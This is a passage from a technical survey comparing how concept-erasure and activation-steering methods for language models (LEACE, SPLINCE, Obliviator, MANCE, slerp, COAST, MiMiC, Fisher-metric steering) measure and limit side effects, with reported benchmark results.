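In LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Removing random directions left it at 0.69. Both erasers remove the same linear information, so SAL's extra 1.5 bits per byte are good evidence of avoidable side effects. It is harder to say how much of LEACE's own increase is a side effect, because a language model presumably needs grammatical information to predict text.

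Small changes at each layer can together ruin a model's predictions. In three of the four Pythia models, scrubbing with LEACE made predictions worse than those of a baseline that ignores context and uses only token frequencies. LEACE's projection can also lengthen some vectors, which an orthogonal projection never does. At certain layers of some models, the activations grew until the computation failed. Blending in some of SAL's projection whenever the total variance would otherwise have increased fixed this.

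### Keeping what a task needs

In the two-coordinate example, orthogonal projection leaves (0, x₂) and LEACE leaves (0.8x₂, x₂). Either result can be computed from the other, so LEACE's smaller change doesn't preserve any extra information.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves a general version of this. If two erasers remove the same directions, a linear classifier trained from scratch without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions after either one. The distance matters when the classifier is regularised or the rest of the model stays frozen. Frozen weights suit activations in which x₁ and x₂ rise and fall together, and LEACE keeps that pattern.

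LEACE's objective does not include the task, so Holstege and colleagues add a second constraint. Their method, SPLINCE, finds the smallest change that removes the covariance with the concept while leaving the covariance with a task label unchanged.

If the task in the example had equal covariance with both coordinates, SPLINCE would replace x₁ with x₂ instead of 0.8x₂. The mean squared change would be 0.40, barely more than LEACE's 0.36. But if the task's covariance with x₁ were five times its covariance with x₂, SPLINCE would replace x₁ with 5x₂, and the change would be 18. Preserving the task can require a very large change when the task and the concept lie in nearly the same direction. Holsteg and colleagues list distortion of the embeddings as a limitation.

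They tested SPLINCE by having a frozen Llama model continue sentences about people with various jobs. They wanted to remove gender stereotypes (a plumber is a man) and keep facts of the language (a waitress is a woman). The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" change when a job's stereotype score or factual score rises by one unit. A factor of 1 means the score has no influence.

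| Model | Score | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Factual | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Factual | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

All three methods remove most of the stereotype, and SPLINCE keeps the most factual influence. In Llama 2, however, SPLINCE increases that influence from 15.71 to 24.27. This is useful if the designer wants the model to rely on facts, but it is a side effect if the goal is minimal change. SPLINCE also sometimes fails at middle layers.

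Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, change the representation before any erasure so that the task and the unwanted concept share less information. With existing erasers, accuracy for the worst-served group then rose by 21.89 points on average, while a similar amount of the concept remained readable. The baseline for measuring the eraser's change is now, in effect, the altered representation rather than the original.

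### Predictors that are not linear

Giving classes the same mean hides a concept only from linear predictors. If one class is more spread out than the other, a nonlinear predictor can still distinguish them by squared distance from the mean. After INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 49.3% on the GloVe words, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so this is a serious gap in the original case for erasure.

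*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) applies RLACE's game to vectors that have first been put through a fixed nonlinear transformation, defined by a kernel. *LEACE* reports that erasers built for one kernel don't protect well against others. It also conjectures that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear predictor without destroying other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. In the worst case, the activations could encode the concept cryptographically. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), which tries to match each class's whole distribution and not only its mean, calls the problem largely open.

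*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) introduces Obliviator, a method that aims to make the activations fully statistically independent of the concept. It minimises HSIC, which adds up the squared covariances between nonlinear functions of the activations and of the concept. With suitable kernels, HSIC is zero only if the two are independent. On BERT, the best earlier methods left a nonlinear predictor of the concept 8 to 14 points above chance, depending on the dataset, while Obliviator reduced it to about chance.

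Erasure lowers accuracy on the task, by an amount that varies a good deal. Obliviator lost less accuracy when it could use the task labels during erasure, and less on newer models than on BERT. With labels and activations from DeepSeek-LLM-7B, accuracy at predicting profession fell only mildly. Akbari and colleagues take this to mean that the loss reflects how a particular model entangles the erased concept with the task, not necessarily a link in the real world. This explanation is incomplete, because if the erased activations are independent of gender, so is any profession predicted from them, and the predictions can't be perfectly accurate as long as some professions in the data have more women than others.

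Obliviator's output may also have a different number of dimensions from the original activation, in which case it can't be put back into the model and its Euclidean distance from the original isn't defined. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, deliberately avoid using distance. They look for the representation that keeps the most mutual information with the original activation (how much one reveals about the other) while remaining independent of the concept. In practice, they train an encoder to produce the erased representation and a decoder to reconstruct the original from that representation and the concept label, so the encoder can drop any information the label can restore.

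When gender prediction on BERT was down to about 56%, roughly chance, their method kept profession accuracy at about 74%. Obliviator kept it at 56% without profession labels and 61% with them. The theory behind their method assumes that the concept is independent of everything worth keeping. Gender and profession aren't independent, so the guarantee holds at best approximately. Mutual information also stays the same under any reversible scrambling, so a representation can score perfectly and still be useless to a frozen model that needs the original format.

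Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, keep the original format but instead define a small change as one that leaves the activation looking like one that natural text produces. They train a small neural network to predict the concept and find the direction in which its output changes fastest. They keep only the part of that direction along which the activation's nearest natural neighbours vary, take a short step along it, and repeat. The strongest version, MANCE++, first runs LEACE and a correction for unequal covariances.

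The tests covered 13 language models and three concepts: gender, safety and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each method was allowed to lower accuracy on a related control, such as profession for gender, by at most one point. Within that limit, a newly trained network still beat the majority guess by an average of 18.3 points after LEACE, 4.3 after Obliviator and 1.6 after MANCE++. The averages exclude cases where a method exceeded the limit, which happened in 6 of 39 cases for MANCE++ and 1 for LEACE. Unlike linear guardedness, this result has no proof, so a stronger predictor might find more.

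When Avitan and colleagues dropped the restriction to natural directions, 5.7 points remained readable, and the method stayed within the limit in only 20 cases. This supports their definition of a small change, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the restriction, because the unrestricted version also used one step size for every activation, whereas MANCE++ adapts the step size to each activation. Gender was the hardest concept to remove. MANCE++ reduced gender prediction to chance in 3 of the 13 models when profession accuracy was allowed to fall by one point, and in 12 when it was allowed to fall by five.

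## Measuring change in activations: steering by length, angle, covariance and transport

Erasure stops later layers from reading a concept, which isn't always what a designer wants. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues point out in *Representation Surgery* (2024) that a model with no representation of toxicity may no longer be able to tell toxic text from other text, and could write more toxic text as a result. Steering keeps the concept in place and moves activations towards the desired side, in this case non-toxic.

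The usual way to compute a steering vector is to take the model's mean activation on texts that show a behaviour and subtract its mean activation on texts that don't.

Let h be an activation and d the steering direction, with length 1. Vector addition replaces h with h + ad, where a is the strength. This is the shortest change that raises the component of h along d by a. With other weighting matrices, the single-goal formula usually gives a change in a different direction. Vector addition therefore relies on the mostly unstated assumption that steps of equal length count as equally large changes in every direction.

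### Keeping the length fixed

The strength a is hard to set. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) found that activations grow longer from layer to layer, so a step large enough to overwhelm an early layer may barely affect a late one. They also note that Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 rescale each activation to a standard length before every attention and feed-forward block. The blocks therefore respond mainly to direction, so they argue that steering should change only direction.

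Slerp (spherical linear interpolation) does this by rotating h straight towards d until the cosine of the angle between them reaches a chosen value α. If h has length 1, the result is

> x = αd + √(1 − α²) u,

where u is the part of h perpendicular to d, rescaled to length 1. With h = (0, 0, 1), d = (1, 0, 0) and α = 0.6, Slerp gives (0.6, 0, 0.8).

Steering by rotation is closer to adding a constraint than to choosing a new distance. The squared Euclidean distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them, so the nearest vector is also the one at the smallest angle. Spherical linear interpolation (slerp) still treats all directions alike, but keeps the vector's length fixed.

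Vu and Nguyen's method, Angular Steering, uses one fixed plane for every activation. The plane contains d and a second direction that captures how steering directions differ between layers. The method rotates the part of h inside the plane to a chosen angle and leaves the rest of h unchanged, so features perpendicular to the plane stay the same. This protects the rest of the model only if its features are close to perpendicular, which is a common but unproven hypothesis about language models.

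A fixed plane also limits control. If only a tenth of an activation's length lies in the plane, no rotation within it can raise the cosine with d above 0.1. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the method's difficulty in reaching a target alignment to the fixed plane. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) criticises the method for moving every activation to the same angle, regardless of the text. A single angle may be fine for refusal, which is close to an on/off behaviour, but on sycophancy the average gain was only 2.2 percentage points.

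### Moving a whole class

Singh and colleagues set a goal for a class of activations instead of a single one. For example, the activations of toxic texts should end up with the same mean as those of non-toxic texts, which do not change. Among the affine maps (multiply by a matrix, then add a constant) that achieve this, the one with the smallest mean squared change adds the non-toxic mean minus the toxic mean to every toxic activation, so here vector addition follows from an explicit goal.

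The mean squared change equals the squared length of the average change plus the variance of the change. The goal fixes the average change, and a constant shift has no variance, so a constant shift meets the goal with the smallest mean squared change.

The same argument works for any weighting matrix, so the choice of weighting makes no difference here. It matters when the goal fixes a single number, such as the component along d, and does not constrain the other directions.

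Matching the means of two classes doesn't match their spread, so Singh and colleagues also derive MiMiC, the smallest affine change that gives the classes the same mean and covariance. In one dimension it sends x to μ₂ + (σ₂/σ₁)(x − μ₁), where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the source class, and μ₂ and σ₂ are those of the target class. Its mean squared change is (μ₂ − μ₁)² + (σ₂ − σ₁)². This is at least as large as the change needed to match the means alone, because the goal is stricter.

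Matching covariances as well as means seems worthwhile for reducing bias. On the biographies task from the previous section, Singh and colleagues moved men's activations towards women's and then trained a classifier to predict profession. With Llama 2 7B, the typical gap in true positive rates between women and men fell from 0.143 to 0.139 when only the means were matched, and to 0.085 when the covariances were matched too. Accuracy fell only from 78.6% to 78.3%.

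The trade-off was clearer when GPT-2 Large generated text. The share of toxic completions fell from 25% to 16% with matched means and to 9% with both. But perplexity, which measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text, rose from 24.7 to 28.0 and then to 30.7.

### Removing or reversing a direction

Steering can also remove a direction, by replacing h with h − (d'h)d. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is the same as LEACE when the activations are standardised, with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. The mean and covariance matrix then drop out of LEACE's formula, leaving an orthogonal projection along the difference between the class means, which is the steering direction.

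Real activations aren't standardised, so plain removal usually changes them more than it needs to. In the two-coordinate erasure example, where the correlation was 0.8, the mean squared change was 1 for plain removal and 0.36 for LEACE. A nonzero mean widens the gap, because plain removal also deletes the average component along d, which LEACE keeps. If that average were 3, plain removal's mean squared change would be 10.

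Subtracting the component along d twice, h − 2(d'h)d, reflects the activation and so reverses the concept. Gaintseva and colleagues derive the smallest affine map that flips the sign of the covariance with the concept. Its change to each activation is twice LEACE's, so the mean squared change in the example is four times as large, at 1.44.

This reversal swaps both sides of a concept that divides the whole dataset in two. A more general method, MidSteer, can turn one concept into another without also doing the reverse, and can handle concepts that cover only part of the data. Since all these maps are affine, a designer can often fold them into the model's weight matrices, which makes the steering a weight edit.

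### Transporting one distribution onto another

Optimal transport is the problem of moving one distribution onto another with the least total distance moved, under a chosen measure of distance. If that measure is squared Euclidean distance and both distributions are Gaussian, MiMiC is the exact solution. If the covariances are also equal, the solution is a shift by the difference in means. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) concludes that steering by a difference in means implicitly assumes equal covariances. Singh and colleagues note that any other metric could be used, so optimal transport doesn't determine which distance to choose.

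Linear-AcT needs less compute and handles each coordinate separately. It sorts the source and target values, pairs them in order, and fits a scale and a shift. *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (2026) points out that such a map can stretch the data but can't rotate it.

Suppose two coordinates each have mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes, but their correlation is 0.8 in the source and −0.8 in the target. Linear-AcT makes no change, because each coordinate already matches. MiMiC reverses the correlation, with a mean squared change of 1.6.

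A map at one layer also changes the inputs to later layers. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced LinEAS, which trains the maps for all layers together so that the steered activations match the target at every layer. With only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, it cut the toxicity of Gemma-2-2B by a factor of 5.5.

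LinEAS can add a penalty on the distance of each coordinate's scale from 1 and its shift from 0. The penalty sets many of these distances to exactly zero, so a small change means one that alters few neurons. With this penalty, Rodríguez and colleagues improved on two earlier methods while intervening on 100 to 1,000 times fewer neurons.

Transport methods also depend on the choice of target distribution. Most count every example of a concept equally, including poor ones. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) gives more weight to examples that contribute more to the model's representation of the concept. It identifies them with influence functions, which estimate the effect of individual data points. The weighting changes the target distribution but not how the method measures an activation's movement. It improved on unweighted transport for toxicity and truthfulness.

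*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single optimal transport plan with a Schrödinger bridge. The method treats activations as points on a sphere, which is reasonable because their lengths within a layer vary by only a few percent in the four models studied. The baseline is random diffusion on the sphere, with no preferred direction. The bridge is the distribution over paths from undesired to desired activations that has the smallest KL divergence from this diffusion.

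Short rotations are much more likely than long ones under diffusion, so the bridge tends to pair nearby examples. The COBRAS method then pulls each activation towards nearby desired examples and pushes it away from nearby undesired ones. A gate weakens the steering when a prompt is unlike the examples.

The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. The truthfulness score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. SphericalSteer is another method that preserves length.

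| Method | Truthfulness score | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.0% | 0.218 | 18.6 |
| Vector addition | 61.0% | 0.152 | 19.6 |
| MiMiC | 52.8% | 0.198 | 18.7 |
| Linear-AcT | 51.0% | 0.199 | 18.5 |
| SphericalSteer | 63.5% | 0.123 | 23.0 |
| COBRAS | 68.1% | 0.107 | 20.1 |

These numbers don't give a clear ranking of the distances, because some methods steer more strongly than others. MiMiC and Linear-AcT barely raise perplexity, but they also remove the least toxicity.

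The results for other models show that keeping the length fixed isn't enough to keep text natural. On Qwen2.5-7B, SphericalSteer raised perplexity from 22 to 68, while vector addition raised it only to 28. On Falcon-7B, SphericalSteer did better, raising perplexity from 15 to 22, compared with 76 for vector addition.

Replacing the spherical geometry in COBRAS with Euclidean geometry made it worse on both the target task and unrelated ones. But the gate, which decides when to steer, may matter more than the choice of distance for limiting side effects. Dalili and colleagues added a simple version of the gate to four methods, including vector addition. All four then scored close to the unsteered model on mathematics and general knowledge, but lost between 1.8 and 4.5 points of truthfulness.

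### Weighting directions by how text uses them

COAST, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, keeps the length fixed but drops the assumption that all directions cost the same. It represents each of the model's other features as a direction f. Steering from h to x changes the alignment with that feature by f'(x − h). Collateral damage is the average square of this change over the non-target features:

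> E[(f'(x − h))²] = (x − h)'Σ(x − h), where Σ = E[ff'].

COAST searches for the x of length 1 that meets a fixed alignment budget, d'x = α, with the least damage.

Nobody has a full list of a model's features, so Σ needs a substitute. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into separate features, could supply a list. But each layer would need its own, and summing over features one at a time ignores how they occur together. Nguyen and colleagues instead scale each activation to length 1 and average hh' over 100,000 tokens of web text. This second-moment matrix is the counterpart of the matrix C in knowledge editing and, like C, counts disturbing a rare feature as a small change.

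COAST reduces to Slerp when its distance weights all directions equally. Every allowed x has the form αd + √(1 − α²)u, where u is a unit vector perpendicular to d. The squared distance from x to h is 2 − 2x'h, in which only the term −2√(1 − α²)u'h depends on u. That term is smallest when u points along the component of h perpendicular to d, which is the direction Slerp uses.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that Slerp is also the right choice for a designer who wants to limit the worst change to any other feature but knows only that those features are roughly perpendicular to d. This is probably the best argument for Slerp.

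To see what the weighting adds, suppose that in the earlier example the first two coordinates of typical activations correlate at 0.8, the third is unrelated to them, and all three have mean 0 and variance 1. Slerp gives (0.6, 0, 0.8), with damage 0.40. The least damaging result is about (0.60, −0.35, 0.72), with damage 0.23. As in ROME's edit, the extra movement in the second coordinate offsets part of the disturbance from the first. The squared Euclidean length of the change rises from 0.40 to 0.56.

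The general case has no simple formula, so COAST starts at the Slerp point and takes downhill steps that keep the length and the alignment fixed. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this method reaches the global minimum if the steps are infinitely small.

### A strong correlation and a small gain

To check the damage measure, Nguyen and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-14B at many strengths, using both vector addition and COAST. On each of six benchmarks, the correlation between damage and accuracy was below −0.9.

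This is weaker support for the weighting than it looks. Stronger steering moves activations further and also reduces accuracy more, so almost any measure of the size of the change would have a strong negative correlation with accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues don't report the correlation for plain squared length, which would show whether the weighting adds anything.

The comparison with Slerp is a better test, because the two methods differ only in the weighting. Nguyen and colleagues steered refusal behaviour in four models and averaged the success rate over a range of steering strengths.

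| Model | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST | Success, Slerp | Success, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.95% | 65.70% | 51.67% | 52.13% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.10% | 60.43% | 52.68% | 54.76% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.41% | 71.39% | 7.64% | 6.93% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71.88% | 72.17% | 19.28% | 19.48% |

Accuracy rose in two models and fell in two, never by more than 0.33 points. Each benchmark has 100 questions, so 0.33 points is about two questions in 600. COAST's most encouraging result was on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, where it beat Slerp in all four models by 0.3 to 2.3 points.

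COAST was up to 20 points more accurate than vector addition at the same success rate, and its success rate was up to 30 points higher than Angular Steering's. Because Slerp performs almost as well as COAST, most of these gains probably come from features the two share. For instance, both use a separate steering direction at each point in the network, while Angular Steering used one direction throughout.

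Weighting could still be useful despite the small gap, because the tested version of COAST takes only one step from Slerp's answer, to save time, and so stays near it. In the three-coordinate example, one step of the same size would achieve about 70% of the possible reduction in damage. But the tested version scales Σ so that its largest eigenvalue is 1, and along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.01 the step would correct only about 0.6% of the displacement. If a few directions dominate Σ, a single step could miss most of the possible improvement.

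The tests also relax the fixed budget by multiplying α by the size of each activation's existing alignment with d, so steering can shrink or reverse that alignment but never make it larger. Under both Slerp and COAST, activations with little alignment to d therefore change little, which leaves less damage for a better weighting to prevent. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the step size explains the cases where Slerp did better.

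Σ may also be the wrong matrix. COAST penalizes movement most along directions in which activations tend to have large components, roughly the opposite of the Mahalanobis norm. Both weightings reflect where activations tend to lie, not how later layers respond when an activation moves. The steering method in *FishBack* avoids this problem by deriving its weights from the model's computation.

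## Measuring change in the model's predictions: KL divergence and the Fisher metric

People who use a language model see only its output, so if two activations lead to the same predictions, the distance between them arguably doesn't matter. On this view, an intervention is small if it barely changes the predictions.

### Distances inside a network depend on the coordinates

A further argument is that Euclidean distance between activations depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, makes this the starting point. The argument has four steps:

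1. Take a trained model and replace every activation h at one layer with Ah, where A is any invertible matrix.
2. Make the next layer multiply its input by A⁻¹ before it does anything else.
3. The next layer now works with the old h, so every prediction is the same as before.
4. The distance between two activations g and h has changed from the length of g − h to the length of A(g − h).

The shortest change also depends on the choice of coordinates, so the same rule can give different interventions for two models that behave identically. Suppose the goal is q'd = 1 with q = (1, 1), for which the shortest change is (0.5, 0.5). Let A multiply the second entry by 10. Each unit of the new second entry counts for a tenth as much, so q becomes (1, 0.1) and the shortest change is about (0.99, 0.099). In the old coordinates this is (0.99, 0.0099), the same change that the weighting matrix diag(1,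 100) produced earlier.

A real transformer's coordinates are slightly less arbitrary than this, because its normalization steps compute the length of an activation. The altered model would therefore need a different normalization formula as well as different weights, but it would still behave the same way.

Output probabilities are easier to compare across models than middle-layer activations. Picozzi took ten models with different architectures and training, and measured the distances between each model's responses to the same texts. The models largely agreed on which texts were close together when the distances came from output probabilities, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The correlation was 0.62 when the distances came from middle-layer activations.

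There is also a standard way to measure small changes in probabilities. If each probability pᵢ changes by a small amount dᵢ, the squared length of the change under the Fisher metric is

> Σ dᵢ² / pᵢ.

By Chentsov's theorem, the Fisher metric is, up to a constant factor, the only Riemannian metric (a rule that assigns lengths to small changes) unchanged by every transformation that preserves statistical information.

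For example, suppose a model prints some token with probability p, and a fair coin then decides whether it appears in black or blue. Each colour has probability p/2, which changes by d/2 if p changes by d. The Fisher metric gives 2(d/2)²/(p/2) = d²/p, the same as without the coin. Squared Euclidean distance falls from d² to d²/2, even though the colour carries no information about the model.

Chentsov's theorem doesn't settle whether a designer should care only about probabilities. The Fisher metric ignores how similar the outcomes are, as *Self-organized robustness in mean-field interacting systems* (2026) points out in a discussion of physical systems. For a language model, moving probability from "large" to "big" counts as much as moving the same amount to "purple", if "big" and "purple" start out equally likely.

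### Steering at the final layer

The link between activations and probabilities is simplest at the final layer. Call its activation λ. Each token y has a fixed vector w_y, and its logit is w_y'λ. A small change δ in λ therefore adds w_y'δ to the logit of y. Entesari and colleagues note that, to second order, the resulting KL divergence is half the variance of these additions, taken under the current probabilities p_y. In matrix form,

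> KL ≈ ½ δ'Hδ, where H = Σ p_y (w_y − w̄)(w_y − w̄)'

and w̄ is the average of the token vectors under the current probabilities. The matrix H is the Fisher metric written in the coordinates of λ.

Consider a model with three possible next tokens: "run" at 40%, "runs" at 40% and "the" at 20%. Their vectors are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The goal is to raise the logit of "runs" by 1 relative to "run", so q = (1, 0). This gives

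> H = [[0.24, −0.08], [−0.08, 0.16]].

The shortest change is (1, 0). It also lowers the probability of "the" from 20% to 11.9%. The smallest change under the Fisher metric is (1, 0.5), which is longer but raises the logit of "the", so the probability of "the" falls only to 18.1%. The KL divergence is 0.097 nats, compared with 0.123 for the shortest change.

"The" still loses some probability because H describes only small changes. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, remove this error with a method called dual steering. They describe each λ by a second set of coordinates, φ(λ), which is the average token vector w̄ that λ produces. If β is the direction that a linear probe uses to read the concept from λ, dual steering adds a multiple of β to φ instead of to λ:

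> φ(λ_new) = φ(λ_old) + tβ.

In the example, φ consists of the probability of "runs" and the probability of "the". Adding a multiple of (1, 0) raises the probability of "runs" and leaves the probability of "the" at exactly 20%. The divergence is then 0.096 nats, the lowest possible for this goal.

The general proof uses the derivative of the old-to-new KL divergence with respect to λ_new, which is φ(λ_new) − φ(λ_old). At the smallest divergence that gives the required value of β'λ, the Lagrange multiplier condition requires this derivative to be a multiple of β. Park and colleagues also prove that dual steering minimises the change in everything except the concept, if the concept's probability separates cleanly from the rest of the prediction. That separation requires the odds of "runs" over "run" to equal those of "walks" over "walk", and likewise for other verbs.

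Setting φ directly is difficult, so in practice the method takes many small steps along H⁻¹β and recomputes H after each one.

Park and colleagues tested dual steering on the language model Gemma-3-4B and on MetaCLIP-2, which matches images to text. In one example, a sentence about costs to taxpayers broke off at "to build and", and they steered the next word from a plain verb to its third-person form. Adding β to λ moved a lot of probability to the unrelated token "to", while dual steering moved it from "maintain" to "maintains". Dual steering also preserved off-target predictions better across a wider set of concepts.

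Ordinary steering sometimes did well, typically when nearly all the probability was already on tokens with a counterpart, such as "run" and "runs". Even then, it could change the ranking of the other tokens more. The proof also assumes that the probe reads the concept with the same accuracy wherever steering takes the activation, which Park and colleagues acknowledge is a strict assumption.

### Carrying the metric back to earlier layers

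Steering usually acts on earlier layers, where H doesn't apply directly. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) criticise using theories of the final layer to justify claims about earlier layers. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in *FishBack* by including the layers between the steered layer and the final layer in the calculation.

Let h now be an activation at an earlier layer, and let f be the function that the remaining layers compute, so that λ = f(h). The Jacobian J is the matrix of rates at which each entry of λ changes with each entry of h. A small change d in h moves λ by about Jd. Substituting this for δ gives

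> KL ≈ ½ (Jd)'H(Jd) = ½ d'Gd, where G = J'HJ.

The matrix G is the pullback Fisher metric. The concept score β'λ changes by β'Jd, which equals q'd, where q = J'β. The solution for a single goal then gives a steering vector in the direction G⁻¹q.

The direction G⁻¹q doesn't depend on the coordinates. If every h becomes Ah, the steering vector becomes AG⁻¹q, the same intervention in the new coordinates. Before steering was developed, *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I* (2013) carried an output metric back through a network to define metrics on its weights.

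Wang and colleagues steered GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B towards three verb forms: third person, progressive and past tense. For each text, they compared two methods at the same probability of the desired form, and only when both could reach that probability. They measured off-target change as the KL divergence over all tokens outside the verb pairs, after rescaling those tokens' probabilities to add up to 1.

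The table shows the median ratio of each rival's off-target divergence to FishBack's. The results for the two 8B models come from early and middle layers.

| Rival method | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in mean activations | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Difference between two prompts | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| Directions from probes on attention heads | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
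| Trained low-rank intervention | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Affine map of Singh and colleagues | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| Best of these five in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |
| FishBack with G replaced by the identity | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

The last row is the best test of the metric, because only the metric changes. The metric seems to help, but FishBack's largest gains seem to come also from other parts of the method, such as computing a new direction for each text and updating it after every step. On Qwen3-8B this comparison covers limited cases, because the version without G reached only 23% to 36% of the targets, depending on the layer.

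The off-target measure also misses side effects that move probability between the verbs and the other tokens, because it rescales the probabilities of those other tokens. In the three-token example it would be zero for every method, even when "the" falls from 20% to 11.9%. The tests used only texts where the three most likely tokens were all relevant verb forms, with a combined probability of at least 70%.

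### Where the advantage fades

Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how much the metric can help. Let κ be the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of G to the smallest. Steering along q, as if G were the identity, changes the model's predictions, as measured by G, by at most (1 + κ)²/(4κ) times the minimum. With κ = 100 this bound is 25.5, the same as the ratio between the even and lopsided changes in the two-entry example. In GPT-2 Small, κ was around 10⁷, which would allow a ratio in the millions. The measured ratio was much smaller, partly because it also depends on q. If q lies along a single eigenvector of G, both methods give the same direction and the ratio is 1.

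The advantage mostly disappeared in the deepest layers tested in the 8B models, about three-quarters of the way through. Only 1 of 18 comparisons remained statistically significant in Llama-3-8B, and 2 of 18 in Qwen3-8B. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a smaller κ at those layers.

That explanation fits Qwen3-8B better than Llama-3-8B. In Llama, κ was nearly the same at layers 16 and 24, but 10 of 18 comparisons were significant at layer 16 and only one was at layer 24. FishBack's advantage also didn't fade in GPT-2 Small, where it held at every layer tested.

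Using H at an earlier layer without the Jacobian gave 1.35 to 3.56 times as much off-target divergence as G in GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-8B. At three of four layers in GPT-2 Small, it was worse than using no metric.

### Predicting the advantage before steering

Picozzi tested whether G can predict its own advantage. For a steering direction u, define the cost per unit of squared progress as

> u'Gu / (q'u)².

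Dividing this quantity for q by its value for the Fisher direction predicts how many times as much the output will change under Euclidean steering as under Fisher steering. In the three-token example, with H in place of G, the values are 0.24 and 0.20, so the predicted ratio is 1.2.

Picozzi computed these predictions before intervening, without fitting any parameters, then made 3,515 measurements across 11 models, three steering goals and three depths. The median measured ratio was 97% of the predicted one. Averaged over models, the measured ratio fell from 92% of the prediction at the smallest of three step sizes to 86% at the middle size and 76% at the largest.

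This is good evidence that G describes local changes accurately in models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. It can't show that output divergence is the right thing to minimise, because the experiment uses that divergence as its measure of success.

The same correction helped with factual edits. For each of 30 facts from CounterFact, Picozzi computed a change to GPT-2's activations that raised the log-odds of the new answer by 5. The Fisher and Euclidean versions used the same rule to select which prompts received the change. Both worked for all 30 facts, but the Fisher version caused 10.6 times less divergence among other tokens (95% interval 8.5 to 13.4). The comparison doesn't show how the method would perform against a weight editor such as ROME.

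A separate direction for every prompt is inconvenient, so Picozzi also averaged G over four reference prompts and learned one steering vector from four others. The vector worked on average across eight new prompts. It also changed the model's continuations of the reference prompts three to six times less than a Euclidean vector did. But G had been averaged over those same reference prompts, so the result doesn't show that the vector would also change continuations of other text less.

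### What the metric misses

Because the Fisher metric is local, it can badly underestimate a large change. Suppose steering adds 10 to the logit of a token whose probability is 0.01%. The probability rises to 69%, and the old-to-new KL divergence is 1.16 nats. The quadratic formula gives 0.005 nats, less than 1/200 of the actual divergence. FishBack and dual steering reduce this problem by taking small steps and recomputing the metric, although on the 8B models FishBack keeps the original Jacobian throughout.

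A related problem arises when the model is confident. If nearly all the probability is on "father" and "uncle", H contains almost no information about the direction from "father" to "mother", and inverting H gives enormous or undefined steps. All these methods therefore use damping, which replaces G or H with G + αI or H + αI, where α is a small positive number.

The damping term αI brings Euclidean distance back in. In the 8B models, Wang and colleagues found that nearly all of G's weight lay in about three to six of 4,096 directions, so αI sets the penalty in most of the others. Picozzi shows that the damped direction is independent of the coordinates only if the damping matrix changes with them. If it is reset to the identity after a change of coordinates, the steering direction changes substantially. Picozzi's experiments use the identity in each model's original coordinates, so the argument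 that the coordinates are arbitrary also applies, to a lesser extent, to the method as tested.

The metric in these experiments also covers only the next token. But changing one token affects the text that follows, and the altered activation can also affect later tokens through attention. Entesari and colleagues partly address this by summing a Fisher penalty over all the positions in a response. They prove that, for small steering vectors, the penalty has the same gradient as the KL divergence of the whole response. There is no such guarantee for large vectors, partly because the penalty uses text written by the unsteered model, and the steered model may write something quite different.

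In their test on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, steering with the Fisher penalty gave a reward of 9.60 and a divergence, summed over each response, of 47.5 nats. Without a penalty, the figures were 9.31 and 162.2. A penalty on Euclidean length gave the lowest divergence, 0.92 nats, but its reward of 8.39 was below the 8.89 from choosing the best of 256 unsteered responses, so this penalty seems to have prevented most of the steering. Because the two penalties gave such different rewards, these results don't show which one gives the lower divergence at a given reward.

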